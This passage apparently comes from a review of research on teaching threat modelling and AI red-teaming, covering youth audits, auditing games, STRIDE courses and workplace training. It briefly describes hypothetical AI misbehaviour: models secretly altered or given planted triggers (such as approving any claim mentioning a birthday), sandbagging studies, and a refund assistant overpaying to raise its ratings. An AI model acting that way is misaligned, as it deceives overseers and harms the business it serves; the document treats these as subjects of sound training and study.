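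That comparison with experts shows that novices can reach sound conclusions about a question they have chosen, given two weeks and a lot of support. In an audit of this kind, people form a hypothesis about the system, test it with carefully chosen inputs, then analyse and report the results. A threat model has to supply the hypotheses, preferably many. The workshop gave the teenagers good practice at the later steps, but their agreement with the experts on one question doesn't show which other questions they should have asked.

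Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, looked at which questions people ask, and how a short lesson changes them. They invited 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, an image search engine and a search bar that completes queries. The participants then had a 15-minute lesson on bias, with discussion of examples such as image searches for "secretary" that returned mostly white women. Afterwards they tried to break the same three systems again, in about half the time. The subjects of their prompts changed as follows:

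| Subject of the prompt | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as race or gender | 11.4% | 48.4% |
| Controversial topics | 28.9% | 14.1% |
| Facts the participant could check | 16.7% | 4.7% |
| Imaginative scenes | 20.2% | 14.1% |
| Open-ended exploration | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Trends among teenagers | 10.5% | 7.8% |

The lesson seems to have strongly affected what people looked for, but it is less clear whether it made them better auditors. Harmful bias rose from 34.5 to 69.7 per cent of the problems they reported, while misinformation fell from 40.0 to 22.7 per cent. If the image generator's worst fault had been inventing false pictures of an election, the lesson might have made the group less likely to find it. However, these shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one must lower the others, and the shorter second round left less time for variety.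 The study also had no comparison group. Still, people who learn threat modelling through examples from a single category are likely to return to that category.

Solyst and colleagues then gave the participants a tool that showed the results of two prompts side by side. Two of the youngest, who had not tried any prompts about social bias even after the lesson, tried some with the tool. Another participant compared "soccer player" with "ballet dancer" and noticed that the generator drew mostly men for the first and mostly women for the second. Comparisons like this show that a test is more informative when the tester changes only one thing. But the tool's instructions included examples about race and gender, and every report participants wrote with it concerned identity, so the tool may have narrowed their attention further.

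### The auditing game

All of these studies had trouble scoring people because nobody knew the full list of faults in the systems they examined. An auditing game avoids this by putting a known fault into a model. *Automating Auditing*, a proposal written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a version with three players:

1. A judge specifies how a language model should behave.
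2. An attacker secretly alters a model so that it breaks the specification, in the worst way that the attacker thinks the auditor will miss.
3. An auditor receives the altered model and can inspect its internal workings, but doesn't see its training data, the original model or any account of the change.
4. The auditor describes what is wrong, and the judge scores the description against what the attacker did.

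In one of the proposal's imagined games, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of politics. The auditor notices only that the model talks about politics too often, and gets a fairly low score for catching part of the change. In another, the attacker tries to remove all of a model's knowledge of transformers, a type of AI system. The auditor reports that the model doesn't know what a transformer is but still knows about one of them, BERT. The judge gives the auditor a high score because the report is correct and the attacker had failed to remove all the knowledge.

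Auditing games appeal to trainers because they know what the fault is and how it got there. They can therefore explain, for example, which clue a learner missed or why a promising idea was wrong. They can also give the same altered model to people who learned in different ways and compare the results. The proposal suggests playing the game to build the skills of auditors, attackers and judges, but it reports no trial of whether this works. Later research on auditing games includes *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), on models that deliberately perform below their ability.

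Finding a hidden aim in the refund assistant would be a good exercise, but it differs from threat modelling because learners know there is one fault to find. A threat modeller has to cover many possible faults without knowing whether any of them exists, and has to decide when to stop. Suppose trainers alter a copy of the assistant so that it approves any claim that mentions a birthday. A learner who discovers this gets full marks, even if she never considers that an honest customer could be paid twice for one order. Another who writes an excellent threat model covering double payments, fraud and the effect of satisfaction ratings scores nothing if she doesn't think of birthdays.

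Trainers also find out little about each learner from a single planted fault, so small groups would be hard to compare. They could find out more by planting several faults of different kinds. They would then need a judge who credits real faults that nobody planted, as in the transformer example.

### Getting a bad output

Much red-teaming practice consists of trying prompts until a model produces something it shouldn't. This takes skill, and learners can see at once whether they have succeeded. But the person who sets the exercise has often done most of the threat modelling already. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, the most detailed instructions named one exact harm, such as step-by-step directions for making the poison ricin. An attacker given that target has to find wording that works, but doesn't have to consider who would want the directions or whether those people could get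 them elsewhere.

In those simulations, AI agents' attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad area of harm or one exact harm than when they named something in between. Even if this is also true of human attackers, a trainer who wrote instructions to maximise successful attacks could name the exact harm and teach learners very little about finding threats themselves.

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) studied aids for rewriting attack prompts with 11 people who evaluate or red-team AI for a living. They worked unaided for about ten minutes, then saw automated suggestions based on categories of risk, and finally spent about half an hour with a tool that rewrites prompts from the point of view of an invented person. Inventing that person could be useful training, because it makes the red-teamer fill in the actor field of a threat model. But everyone used the aids in the same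 order, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice. Nobody worked unaided again at the end, so it also can't show what people would retain.

Public red-teaming events, such as the one at DEF CON, let many volunteers practise, but a tally of their successful attacks would have the same limitation. If participants wrote down the threats they identified before attacking, organisers could score those separately from the attacks and see whether the same people are best at both.

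## Classroom studies of people learning threat modelling

University courses in software security offer some of the most direct evidence of how well people write threat models soon after they learn how. Students identify threats to a whole system, and researchers then check each one. However, the researchers have mostly tested how well a method of analysis works, so their studies provide less evidence about how to teach one.

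### How STRIDE works

Most of these students used Microsoft's STRIDE method. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, divides it into four steps. The analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through the system. The diagram has four kinds of element: external entities such as users, processes that act on data, data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The analyst also writes down security assumptions, such as whether an attacker could eavesdrop on the network.

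In the second step, the analyst matches each element to the kinds of threat that can affect it. The six kinds give the method its name:

- Spoofing: someone impersonates another user or program
- Tampering: someone changes data or other resources without permission
- Repudiation: a user can deny having done something
- Information disclosure: someone obtains private information
- Denial of service: someone makes the system unavailable to its users
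- Elevation of privilege: someone gains access that the system normally reserves for others

The type of element determines which of the six apply. For the shop's refund assistant, the mapping would look like this:

| Type of element | Example | Threats to check |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | The customer | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | An incoming email | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
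| Data store | The record of past refunds | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | The assistant | All six |

Even this small system gives the analyst a lot to check. Suppose the diagram has two external entities (the customer and a payment company), one process, two data stores and five data flows. The analyst has 2 × 2 + 1 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 31 combinations of element and threat to consider.

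The third step is to find specific threats. For each combination, the analyst consults a threat tree, a branching checklist that runs from a general threat to particular ways of carrying it out. The standard book on STRIDE has 12 of these trees. The analyst discards any entry that conflicts with the assumptions, such as an attack on encryption when the system doesn't encrypt its messages.

Finally, the analyst documents the threats. STRIDE doesn't require a particular format, so the students taught by Scandariato and colleagues wrote misuse cases, which describe step by step how someone would abuse the system. Their template also had a section on how to prevent or detect the abuse.

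An analyst using STRIDE would probably find the threat of a dishonest stranger tricking the refund assistant into paying. An honest customer being paid twice is harder to fit into its categories, because nobody has impersonated anyone, tampered with anything or gained special access. An assistant that overpays customers to raise its satisfaction ratings is harder to categorise for the same reason. An analyst could work carefully through all 31 combinations and still miss the threat that costs the shop most.

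### What students found after three lectures

Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 final-year master's students in computer science at KU Leuven, in Belgium. The students attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, which included a complete STRIDE analysis of a healthcare system. They then analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers in teams, starting in a four-hour supervised lab and finishing at home over about ten days. They had 50 pages of documentation on the system and the catalogue of threat trees.

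In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in 10 teams. The average team reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 invalid ones, and missed 38.7. From these averages:

precision = 21.1 / (21.1 + 4.9) = 0.81

recall = 21.1 / (21.1 + 38.7) = 0.35

The paper gives 0.81 and 0.36. Recall differs slightly because the researchers averaged the teams' individual recall scores.

Teams varied widely around those averages. One found only 8 valid threats, while another found 53 and missed just 2. Without that best team, average recall drops to 0.29, and half of all ten teams had a recall of 0.25 or less. The best team had analysed the smallest diagram, with seven elements, so a narrow scope may have helped. But across the ten teams, neither diagram size nor hours spent predicted how many valid threats a team found.

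In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system to which they had added logins and access controls. Their results were similar but slightly worse:

| Measure | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 16 |
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
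| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The hours are totals across each team's members. The rate of 1.8 threats an hour counts only the time spent finding threats, and it falls to 0.9 when the time spent documenting them is included. Two experts independently scored the earlier reports, but only one scored the third-year reports. Four teams are too few to show whether the extra safeguards made the task harder.

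The students made some mistakes that a teacher could address. About half of the repudiation threats they reported were invalid, often because the description was too vague to show that the threat could happen. They also misread the assumptions and so kept catalogue entries that didn't apply. They missed nearly three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found.

Perhaps most worryingly, students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. They typically rated the first two steps of STRIDE as easy and the last two as normal, and they also seemed overconfident to the researchers in conversations at the final exams. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more valid ones, with a correlation of 0.81. With only ten teams, that could partly be luck, and it's unclear whether awareness of the difficulty made teams search harder or the other way round. Scandariato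 and colleagues recommend that training stress overlooked threats.

In the third year, students also wrote security requirements for logins and access before and after using STRIDE. At first, no team explained what would make someone an authenticated customer or considered who could delete information. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that were hard to guess, sessions that expired and monitoring for suspicious logins. But by then they had also spent many more hours thinking about the system, and the researchers treat the comparison as preliminary.

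These results don't show how much the lectures helped, because every student who attempted the publishing system had the same lectures, including the complete healthcare example. The study gives teachers a useful idea of what students can do after such a course, but another course might have produced better or worse results.

### What counts as a find

The reference list in the Leuven study came from the same catalogue that the students were using. Before reading the reports, the two experts decided which of its entries applied to the publishing system, which gave each team about 60 threats to find. The threats that the typical student missed were therefore in the catalogue they had been told to use. This looks like a failure to work through a long list rather than a lack of imagination. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and suspected that the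 number of entries had overwhelmed the teams. The tree for denial of service alone had 20 endpoints, counting those in other trees that it referred to.

The teams grouped similar elements, as STRIDE's documentation allows, and described each kind of threat once. If they had applied every relevant entry to every element of their diagrams, the list would have been far longer, with 214 threats on average.

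The scoring rule counted a threat as valid only if it clearly matched an endpoint in the catalogue, fitted the assumptions and was realistic. Reporting a real danger missing from the catalogue would therefore have lowered a team's precision, so the scores mainly measure how thoroughly the students applied the catalogue.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) proposes instead scoring threat models against applications deliberately built with security flaws. Since these flaws are real, experts don't have to agree on what might go wrong. As in the auditing game, however, this method covers only flaws that someone already knows about. Scorers also have to decide whether a broad threat in a design matches a specific flaw in the finished software.

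Another weakness of counting is that a vague threat can score as much as a precise one. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) sorted the attack scenarios in 41 participants' work into three levels. Generic scenarios came straight from STRIDE or from LINDDUN, a similar method for privacy. Outlined scenarios added some detail, such as a database storing data as clear text. Custom scenarios were highly specific, such as a device with an insecure version of Bluetooth, or didn't obviously come from a catalogue. A teacher could use these levels to see whether students are moving beyond copying, although a specific threat can still be wrong.

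### Catalogues, cards and imagined attackers

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University compared STRIDE with two methods that rely less on checklists. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes the study, whose more than 250 participants included novices, practitioners returning to study and working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one system, then learned another and applied it to a second system. The systems were an aircraft maintenance app and a drone.

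The STRIDE teams used a lightweight version that the institute adopted from Ford, the car maker. Security Cards, from the University of Washington, is a pack of physical cards meant to encourage brainstorming. The cards cover four subjects: the effect on people, and the attacker's motivations, resources and methods. In Mead's later instructions, participants read at least one card on each subject, sort the cards by how relevant and risky they are for the system, and keep even unlikely ideas at first.

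Persona non Grata, from DePaul University, starts with an imaginary person the system's owners wouldn't want using it. The team describes that person's motivations, goals and skills, then works out what he or she could do. Mead's example persona, Mike, is based on a man who caused a sewage spill in Queensland, Australia, in 2000. Mike used to install radio-controlled sewage equipment for a contractor and knows it well. He wants revenge after the local authority refuses to hire him. The team can then trace an attack in which he steals a computer and a radio, builds a fake control station, disables the alarms and orders the pumps to release sewage.

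The three methods led to different patterns of results:

| Method | Teams in the comparison | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Great variation between teams |
| Security Cards | 23 | The most types of threat, but substantial variation between teams |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | A narrower range of threats, but the most consistent results |

This trade-off matters when an organisation chooses which method to teach. If it has only one small team, it may prefer a method that gives predictable results, as long as it knows which threats the method tends to miss. If several teams will examine the same system, variation is less of a problem, because one team may find what another overlooked. But teams using the same method all missed some of the same types of threat, so extra teams with the same training may miss them too.

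According to Mead, no single method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This is broadly consistent with the low recall at Leuven, even though the systems, methods and participants differed. The institute mainly measured how many of the professionals' threat types the teams also found. Teams using some methods reported many threats outside the professionals' list, and Mead acknowledges that these could be errors or just unusual ideas. An organisation that wants new ideas would need to know which of these threats were errors.

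Mead expected that combining Security Cards and Persona non Grata would give a more complete and consistent picture. In the proposed procedure, people brainstorm with the cards, describe possible attackers, discard those with no realistic way in, and work out the rest in detail. Discarding ideas only after the brainstorm seems sensible for a course too, because generating threats and rejecting invalid ones are different skills.

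Pooling several teams' work is another way to find more threats. In a follow-up study, 108 students in teams of three or four applied Persona non Grata to a drone system, and the researchers developed a procedure for merging the teams' threats and removing duplicates. If three teams each found 36 per cent of the threats independently, together they would find about 74 per cent. Real teams would probably find fewer, because they tend to find the same obvious threats, especially if they attended the same lectures.

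### A lecture on systems thinking

A teacher at Purdue University noticed that students who used STRIDE examined each component of a system but seldom considered what could go wrong between components. In the autumn of 2023, he added one lecture on systems thinking, which means looking at how the parts of a system affect one another and the whole.

*Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) compared work from that term with work from two earlier terms. Each term, teams of third- and fourth-year students had built a version of a software registry, an online store of reusable code, and written a final report that had to persuade an imaginary customer that the registry was secure. The researchers randomly chose five team reports from each term, 15 in all, and scored them with two new rubrics (tables that describe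 what work at each level looks like).

Each rubric runs from 0 (no response) to 3 (advanced work). The STRIDE rubric covers the diagram and documentation, each of the six kinds of threat, and the proposed remedies. To score 1 for spoofing, a team must define it and say which part of the system it affects. A score of 2 also requires naming the security property at stake, such as authentication, and a score of 3 requires describing the extent and importance of the threat.

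The systems-thinking rubric has four parts: distinctions between components and the system, how parts form a whole, relationships between components, and different perspectives, such as those of insiders and outsiders. The average scores were:

| Part of the rubrics | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE: modelling | 2.85 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| STRIDE: threat analysis | 2.49 | 2.40 | 2.74 |
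| Distinctions | 1.60 | 1.40 | 2.60 |
| Systems | 1.20 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Relationships | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Perspectives | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

Most of the 2023 teams identified threats that arose from interactions between components, which earlier teams had largely ignored. The single lecture may not account for this improvement, because other things changed in the same term. Students began to use ThreatModeler, a commercial tool that identifies threats automatically from a diagram and recommends remedies. Joshi and colleagues credit the tool with helping students to draw more detailed diagrams, which raised the scores for distinctions.

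The teacher also reworded the assignment to ask directly whether any risk emerged from the interaction of several components. Students were to describe a case if they could, and to say whether they had found the risk during their STRIDE analysis or "only just now". A team could therefore score higher because the question prompted it to look for such risks, whatever it had learned from the lecture.

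The scores fit this explanation quite well. They improved most for relationships, the subject of the new question. Scores for perspectives were no better than in 2021, when the assignment already asked students to describe the untrusted party at each boundary. With five reports a term, though, one or two unusual teams could also have produced these scores. To separate the three changes, the teacher could have given every team the tool and the new assignment but randomly chosen half of the teams to attend the lecture before writing their reports.

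The rubrics are useful whatever caused the improvement. They let teachers judge how well students explain a threat, which precision and recall don't measure, and they don't require a complete reference list. They could also help teachers give feedback on particular weaknesses. The two scorers agreed on about 94 per cent of ratings, but they had developed the rubrics together, and other teachers might disagree about what counts as a "nuanced" analysis. A rubric can also reward detail that doesn't improve the analysis. One of the strongest 2023 teams listed many more safeguards than a 2021 team did, but that doesn't prove it considered the right threats.

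### When researchers repeat an experiment

Two other experiments compared versions of STRIDE. In the per-element version, the analyst examines each part of the diagram separately. In the per-interaction version, the analyst examines each exchange between parts, such as a command from a home monitoring system to one of its devices. Given Purdue's concern about overlooked interactions, one might expect the per-interaction version to work better.

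In the original experiment, published by Tuma and Scandariato in 2018, it didn't. They studied 110 students, and the per-element teams had better recall. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, mostly in pairs. They didn't measure recall, but on the other measures the small differences between the versions changed direction:

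| Measure | Original: per element | Original: per interaction | Replication: per element | Replication: per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid threats per team | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Invalid threats per team | 14.2 | 15 | 11.25 | 9.50 |
| Valid threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

None of these differences between versions was statistically significant. In the replication, Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two versions were equally good to within a narrow margin, and couldn't establish that either. The experiments therefore give no firm reason to teach one version over the other, except perhaps the better recall with the per-element version in 2018.

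A single team could strongly affect the averages. One of the twelve per-element teams in the replication reported 63 invalid threats, nearly half of that group's total. At least one team in each group listed many kinds of threat without a description, an assumption or both, despite repeated warnings in the training videos. The scorers counted these entries as invalid, so these low scores partly reflect incomplete forms.

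Precision was much higher at Leuven, where the lectures were longer. But the Leuven teams also had about ten days for the task, while the replication's students had about two hours, and the two studies used different systems and scoring rules. Comparing them therefore can't isolate the effect of the teaching.

Other results have also changed when experiments were repeated. Mbaka and Tuma report that Labunets and colleagues first found that people identified threats more effectively with a visual method of risk assessment than with a textual one. When they repeated the experiment, the two methods produced threats of statistically equivalent quality. Course designers should be wary of choosing a method because it did better in a single classroom trial.

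Both STRIDE experiments, like the Leuven study, found that students identified fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than other kinds. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, note that experts tend to spread their attention more evenly across the six categories. A teacher could use that spread to check a student's work quickly, without a reference list. The check is rough, because some systems face more threats of one kind.

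### Students without a technical background

Most of these studies involved computer science students, but AI red teams also recruit doctors, linguists and other specialists. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, tested whether such people could use attack-defence trees, a common kind of diagram. Each tree has the attacker's goal at the top and branches into the steps that would achieve it. At some points the attacker needs only one of the branches, and at others all of them. The tree also shows defences and ways around them.

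Of the 102 participants, 53 had a strong background in computer science and 49 had a limited one. They answered questions about trees and drew one for a scenario of their own choice. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how they used the trees or what they thought of them, and both groups drew trees of similar quality. An earlier study by Lallie and colleagues, which Schiele and Gadyatskaya discuss, found that computer scientists did much better with two related kinds of diagram.

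The newer result suggests that people from outside computing can learn to set out the path of an attack, which is encouraging for mixed teams. However, participants who choose their own scenario can pick one they understand. A doctor might draw an excellent attack tree for stealing medicines from a hospital and still have little idea how someone would attack an AI system.

### AI-written advice

AI models can now write threat scenarios that security experts find convincing. *Auspex* (2025) describes one such tool, and six of the eight experts who assessed it said its scenarios reflected realistic threats to their systems. Experts can reject unrealistic scenarios, but students may not know enough to do so.

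Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, studied how people judge threats with and without AI advice. They published the plan for an experiment with practitioners, along with a pilot on 41 master's students. After four and a half hours of training, the students read about two common tasks in software development. For each task, they were asked to pick out the realistic threats from a list of ten, five of which the researchers had made false. In one false threat, an outsider with no account could insert code into a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

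The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups. One had a data flow diagram, one could ask ChatGPT-3.5 for advice, one had both and one had neither. The last column of this table combines the averages for real and false threats:

| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
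| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with AI advice accepted more real threats, but also more false ones. Those with both kinds of help did little better than tossing a coin, which would get 10 right on average. The groups had only about ten people each, so this surprisingly poor result may be partly due to chance. All the students with AI advice accepted the model's first answer, and nearly all of them had little or no practical security experience.

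ChatGPT-3.5 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But students would still need to recognise the remaining errors, and better advice wouldn't necessarily teach them to question it. The pilot didn't test the rule of thinking first and consulting the AI afterwards, but if students wrote down their first judgements, a teacher could at least see which mistakes were theirs and which came from the model.

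*Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, describes a later experiment with 98 participants that was about the diagrams, not the AI advice.

### Why so few studies compare ways of teaching

Most of this research comes from software engineers, who want to know which method a company should adopt. To compare methods fairly, they try to keep the teaching the same. At Leuven, the syllabus, materials and teachers didn't change over the three years. In the replication of the STRIDE experiment, the two groups watched different training videos only because each had to learn a different version of the method. Nobody taught the same version in two ways to see which worked better.

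Comparisons of methods often measure only part of what a trainer needs to know. For example, Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases in an experiment with 63 students, and the results suggested that attack trees might help people find more threats. But as Scandariato and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't assess whether those threats were correct. A method could therefore score very well on such a test by encouraging students to write down everything they can think of.

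The large differences between teams make it even harder to compare ways of teaching. At Leuven, teams found an average of 21.1 valid threats, with a standard deviation of 13.8. If a better way of teaching helped each team find five more valid threats, the effect size would be 5 / 13.8, or about 0.36. Researchers would need roughly 120 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, whereas the Leuven study had 14 teams in three years.

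Researchers could reduce that number by testing students individually before and after the course, on systems of similar difficulty, and comparing how much each improved. They could also remove some of the variation between students by giving everyone the same diagram to analyse, as Tuma and Mbaka planned to do in their later experiments.

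## Threat modelling taught at work

Employers can spare less time than universities for teaching threat modelling, but their staff already know the systems they will analyse. In 2017, researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity to 25 of the 67 employees at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Each employee learned the method in about two hours. *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018) describes the training and the next four months. The 25 employees had worked in IT and security for an average of 14.7 years, but none had applied a threat modelling method before.

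### The Center of Gravity method

The method comes from nineteenth-century military strategy, where a centre of gravity is the main source of an army's power to reach its objective. The analyst starts with what the organisation wants to achieve, finds the one asset that everything else depends on, and works out what could disable it. The table shows the steps, with answers from one of the New York security analysts and possible answers for the shop's refund assistant. The New York analyst chose an endpoint detection tool, which monitors individual computers for suspicious activity.

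| Step | Question | Security analyst | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | What are we trying to achieve? | Defend workstations and respond to threats | Pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones |
| Assets | What do we use to achieve it? | Network inspectors, the detection tool, log collectors | The assistant, order lookup, refund record, payment account |
| Centre of gravity | Which asset do the others depend on? | The detection tool | The assistant |
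| Critical capability | What does it do? | Blocks intrusions | Issues refunds |
| Critical requirement | What does it use to do that? | Up-to-date descriptions of known threats | An accurate record of past refunds |
| Critical vulnerability | What would stop that requirement from working? | Corrupted descriptions | The shop updates the record only overnight |
| Threat capability | What could take advantage of this? | Tampering with an update | Two claims for one order on the same day |
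| Threat requirement | What would that take? | Access to the update mechanism | An email account |
| Defence plan | What would prevent it? | Check each update before installing it | Update the record after every payment |

A real analysis branches, because the centre of gravity usually has several capabilities and each capability has several requirements. The method covers accidents as well as attacks, so it easily fits the case of the honest customer who gets paid twice, which was hard to fit into STRIDE.

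However, the whole analysis depends on the objective in the first row. The shop's objective doesn't mention customers' wellbeing, so an analyst could follow every step and never consider a reply that harms a distressed customer. AI red-teamers who used this method would need to write the safety of users and bystanders into the objective. Looking for a single central asset can also be awkward. One New York participant complained that part of his centre of gravity was in a cloud service he couldn't see, and a shop that rents its language model from another company would have the same problem.

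### Two hours of training

The training began with a 60-minute group class. The instructor explained the method and led the group through a complete analysis of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*. In the analysis, the superlaser is a critical requirement, an exhaust port makes it vulnerable, and the defence plan is to hide the port or put guns beside it. The group then analysed an invented online shop without the instructor's help. The instructor had watched Cyber Command's staff at work for four days, but avoided examples from their systems so that the staff wouldn't learn a set of approved answers.

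Each participant then applied the method to their own job in a 60-minute individual session. An interviewer helped by repeating their earlier answers but added no new ideas, so participants got supported practice but little explanatory feedback. On average, they finished the analysis and a defence plan in just under 37 minutes.

Without prompting, 24 of the 25 participants said this session helped them understand the method better than the class alone. This suggests that practising on one's own work helps, but everyone took the class first and the researchers didn't test comprehension between the class and the session, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

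Two of Cyber Command's leaders, who had also learned the method, jointly rated the resulting analyses on a six-point scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". For example, they rated how likely it was that the threats a person had named would exploit the vulnerabilities. The researchers counted a rating of "somewhat likely" as accurate, which makes a considerable difference:

| Part of the analysis | Counted as accurate, out of 25 | Rated "likely" or "extremely likely" |
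|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity | 22 | 12 |
| Critical vulnerabilities | 25 | 13 |
| Threat capabilities and requirements | 23 | 13 |
| Defence plan | 24 | 16 |

The leaders considered 16 of the plans detailed enough to carry out. One of the less detailed plans listed little more than a tested backup, "better change control" and "better roll back procedures".

Together, the plans contained 147 mitigation strategies. Participants thought that 33 per cent were new, 31 per cent would improve existing defences and 36 per cent were already in place. The total probably includes duplicates, since it matches an average of 5.9 strategies across 25 plans, and several people made the same suggestions.

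After 30 days, 20 participants said they used ideas from the method in their daily work. They averaged 78 per cent on four multiple-choice questions about it, up from 69 per cent straight after the training. However, only 13 of the 25 could pick out a critical capability from three options, when guessing would have produced about eight correct answers. People could evidently get some use from the method without mastering its vocabulary.

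Over 120 days, Cyber Command introduced eight kinds of safeguard from the plans, and the researchers counted security events for three of them:

- 1,331 new sensors on previously unmonitored machines detected 541 intrusion attempts.
- Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts.
- A 24-hour trial that invited outside researchers to look for flaws led to the discovery of three vulnerabilities in a public web server.

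### How much the training explains

The city's systems were probably safer as a result, but the study had no comparison group, so it's hard to say how much the method or the teaching contributed. If Cyber Command had simply given each employee two hours to write down what worried them, people with that much experience might well have suggested multi-factor authentication and more sensors anyway. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the recommendations were straightforward, but reply that the organisation hadn't adopted them despite following official standards. That is a good argument for setting time aside to think about threats, but a weaker one for using Center of Gravity in particular.

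The counts of security events also depend on much besides threat modelling. The number of intrusion attempts depends on how many attackers try, and outsiders found the flaws in the web server. Cyber Command acted on its plans unusually fast. Within a week of their sessions, six participants had turned a meeting-room wall into a board of urgent priorities, which leaders later made part of the organisation's formal project management. An equally good threat model might achieve nothing in an organisation that did not act on it.

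The participants had volunteered, so they may have been keener than their colleagues to use what they learned. They also knew what the researchers hoped to find, although the surveys were anonymous and the researchers stayed away for the 30 days before the follow-up. The two leaders had an interest in their organisation looking competent, and they rated jointly, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed independently. They did spot and reject a fake analysis that the researchers had slipped in, so they weren't approving everything.

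The most important gap for a trainer is that nobody measured missed threats. The leaders judged only what participants had written, so they measured something closer to precision than to recall. High accuracy in New York is therefore compatible with the results from Leuven, where students listed mostly valid threats but missed many others. Cyber Command's staff may have missed just as many, or their experience may have helped them miss far fewer.

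The participants may well have missed quite a lot. They concentrated on one asset each and spent an average of five and a half minutes describing its vulnerabilities. One leader who finished in 22 minutes said he would need much more time to develop his ideas.

People's jobs also influenced what they noticed. Of the 18 technicians, 16 chose a digital security tool as their centre of gravity, while four of the six support staff chose something less tangible, such as relationships, funding or policies. A technician's analysis could be accurate and still omit the danger that an agreement with the police depends on one person's friendships. If several people analysed the same system, a trainer could combine the valid threats they found into a rough reference list and show each person what they had missed.

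### How working practitioners learn

Many development teams get less than two hours of teaching in threat modelling. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners from seven large organisations, most of them in sectors such as energy, finance and transport. Typically, a facilitator from the security team runs a session with the developers, an architect and the person responsible for the product. The session starts with an introduction, which can be as short as two or three slides or as long as 45 minutes. The group then analyses its own system, often with a loose version of STRIDE.

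Most of the security teams had themselves learned threat modelling gradually from books and one another. At the one organisation that hired an outside expert, an employee shadowed the expert for three months and found it very helpful.

This arrangement gets threat models written, but few people seem to learn to write them alone. Interviewees said that separate learning materials weren't enough, and one doubted that teams even read them. Another thought that developers could do most of the task after seeing it once, but would need a security expert for the last 5 per cent. That 5 per cent may well include the most important threats.

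One interviewee was wary of worked examples because they take a long time to create and are no better than a checklist if teams only look for the problems shown. In the interviewee's experience, teams tend to repeat those problems and overlook others. This is one person's impression, but the teenagers also looked mostly for bias after a lesson on bias. The New York instructor avoided local examples out of a similar concern.

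The Dutch organisations had no strict rule for deciding when an analysis was complete. Sessions usually ended when nobody could think of another threat or the group had covered every part of the system. Running out of ideas is a poor test of completeness, because it also happens when people don't know enough. The organisations also had no good way to measure whether threat modelling worked, which one interviewee called "an article of faith". Another interviewee suggested comparing threat models with the results of penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with permission. Trainers could use the same comparison to show teams which threats they had missed.

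Most interviewees advocated threat modelling, and none of the organisations had tried it and given up, so these accounts may be more favourable than usual.

### Experts who skip around

Courses usually teach threat modelling in a fixed order: describe the system, find threats, choose remedies, then check the work. Experienced people often don't follow this order. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) watched 12 security experts from the medical device industry, most of whom had at least ten years' experience. Each expert thought aloud while analysing two of three imaginary devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. The researchers didn't tell them which method to use.

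Of the 24 analyses, 11 mixed several ways of moving through the system. Six went through the components one by one, six followed particular uses of the device, such as a surgeon performing an operation, and one examined each pair of communicating components in turn. Several experts began with a remedy. One, for example, proposed hardware limits to keep the insulin pump within safe bounds, without first describing an attack.

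This habit makes experts hard to score. Only five of the 12 named elevation of privilege as a threat, yet all 12 proposed controls on what each user could do. The other seven had probably considered the threat without naming it. A teacher who counts only named threats could underrate students in the same way.

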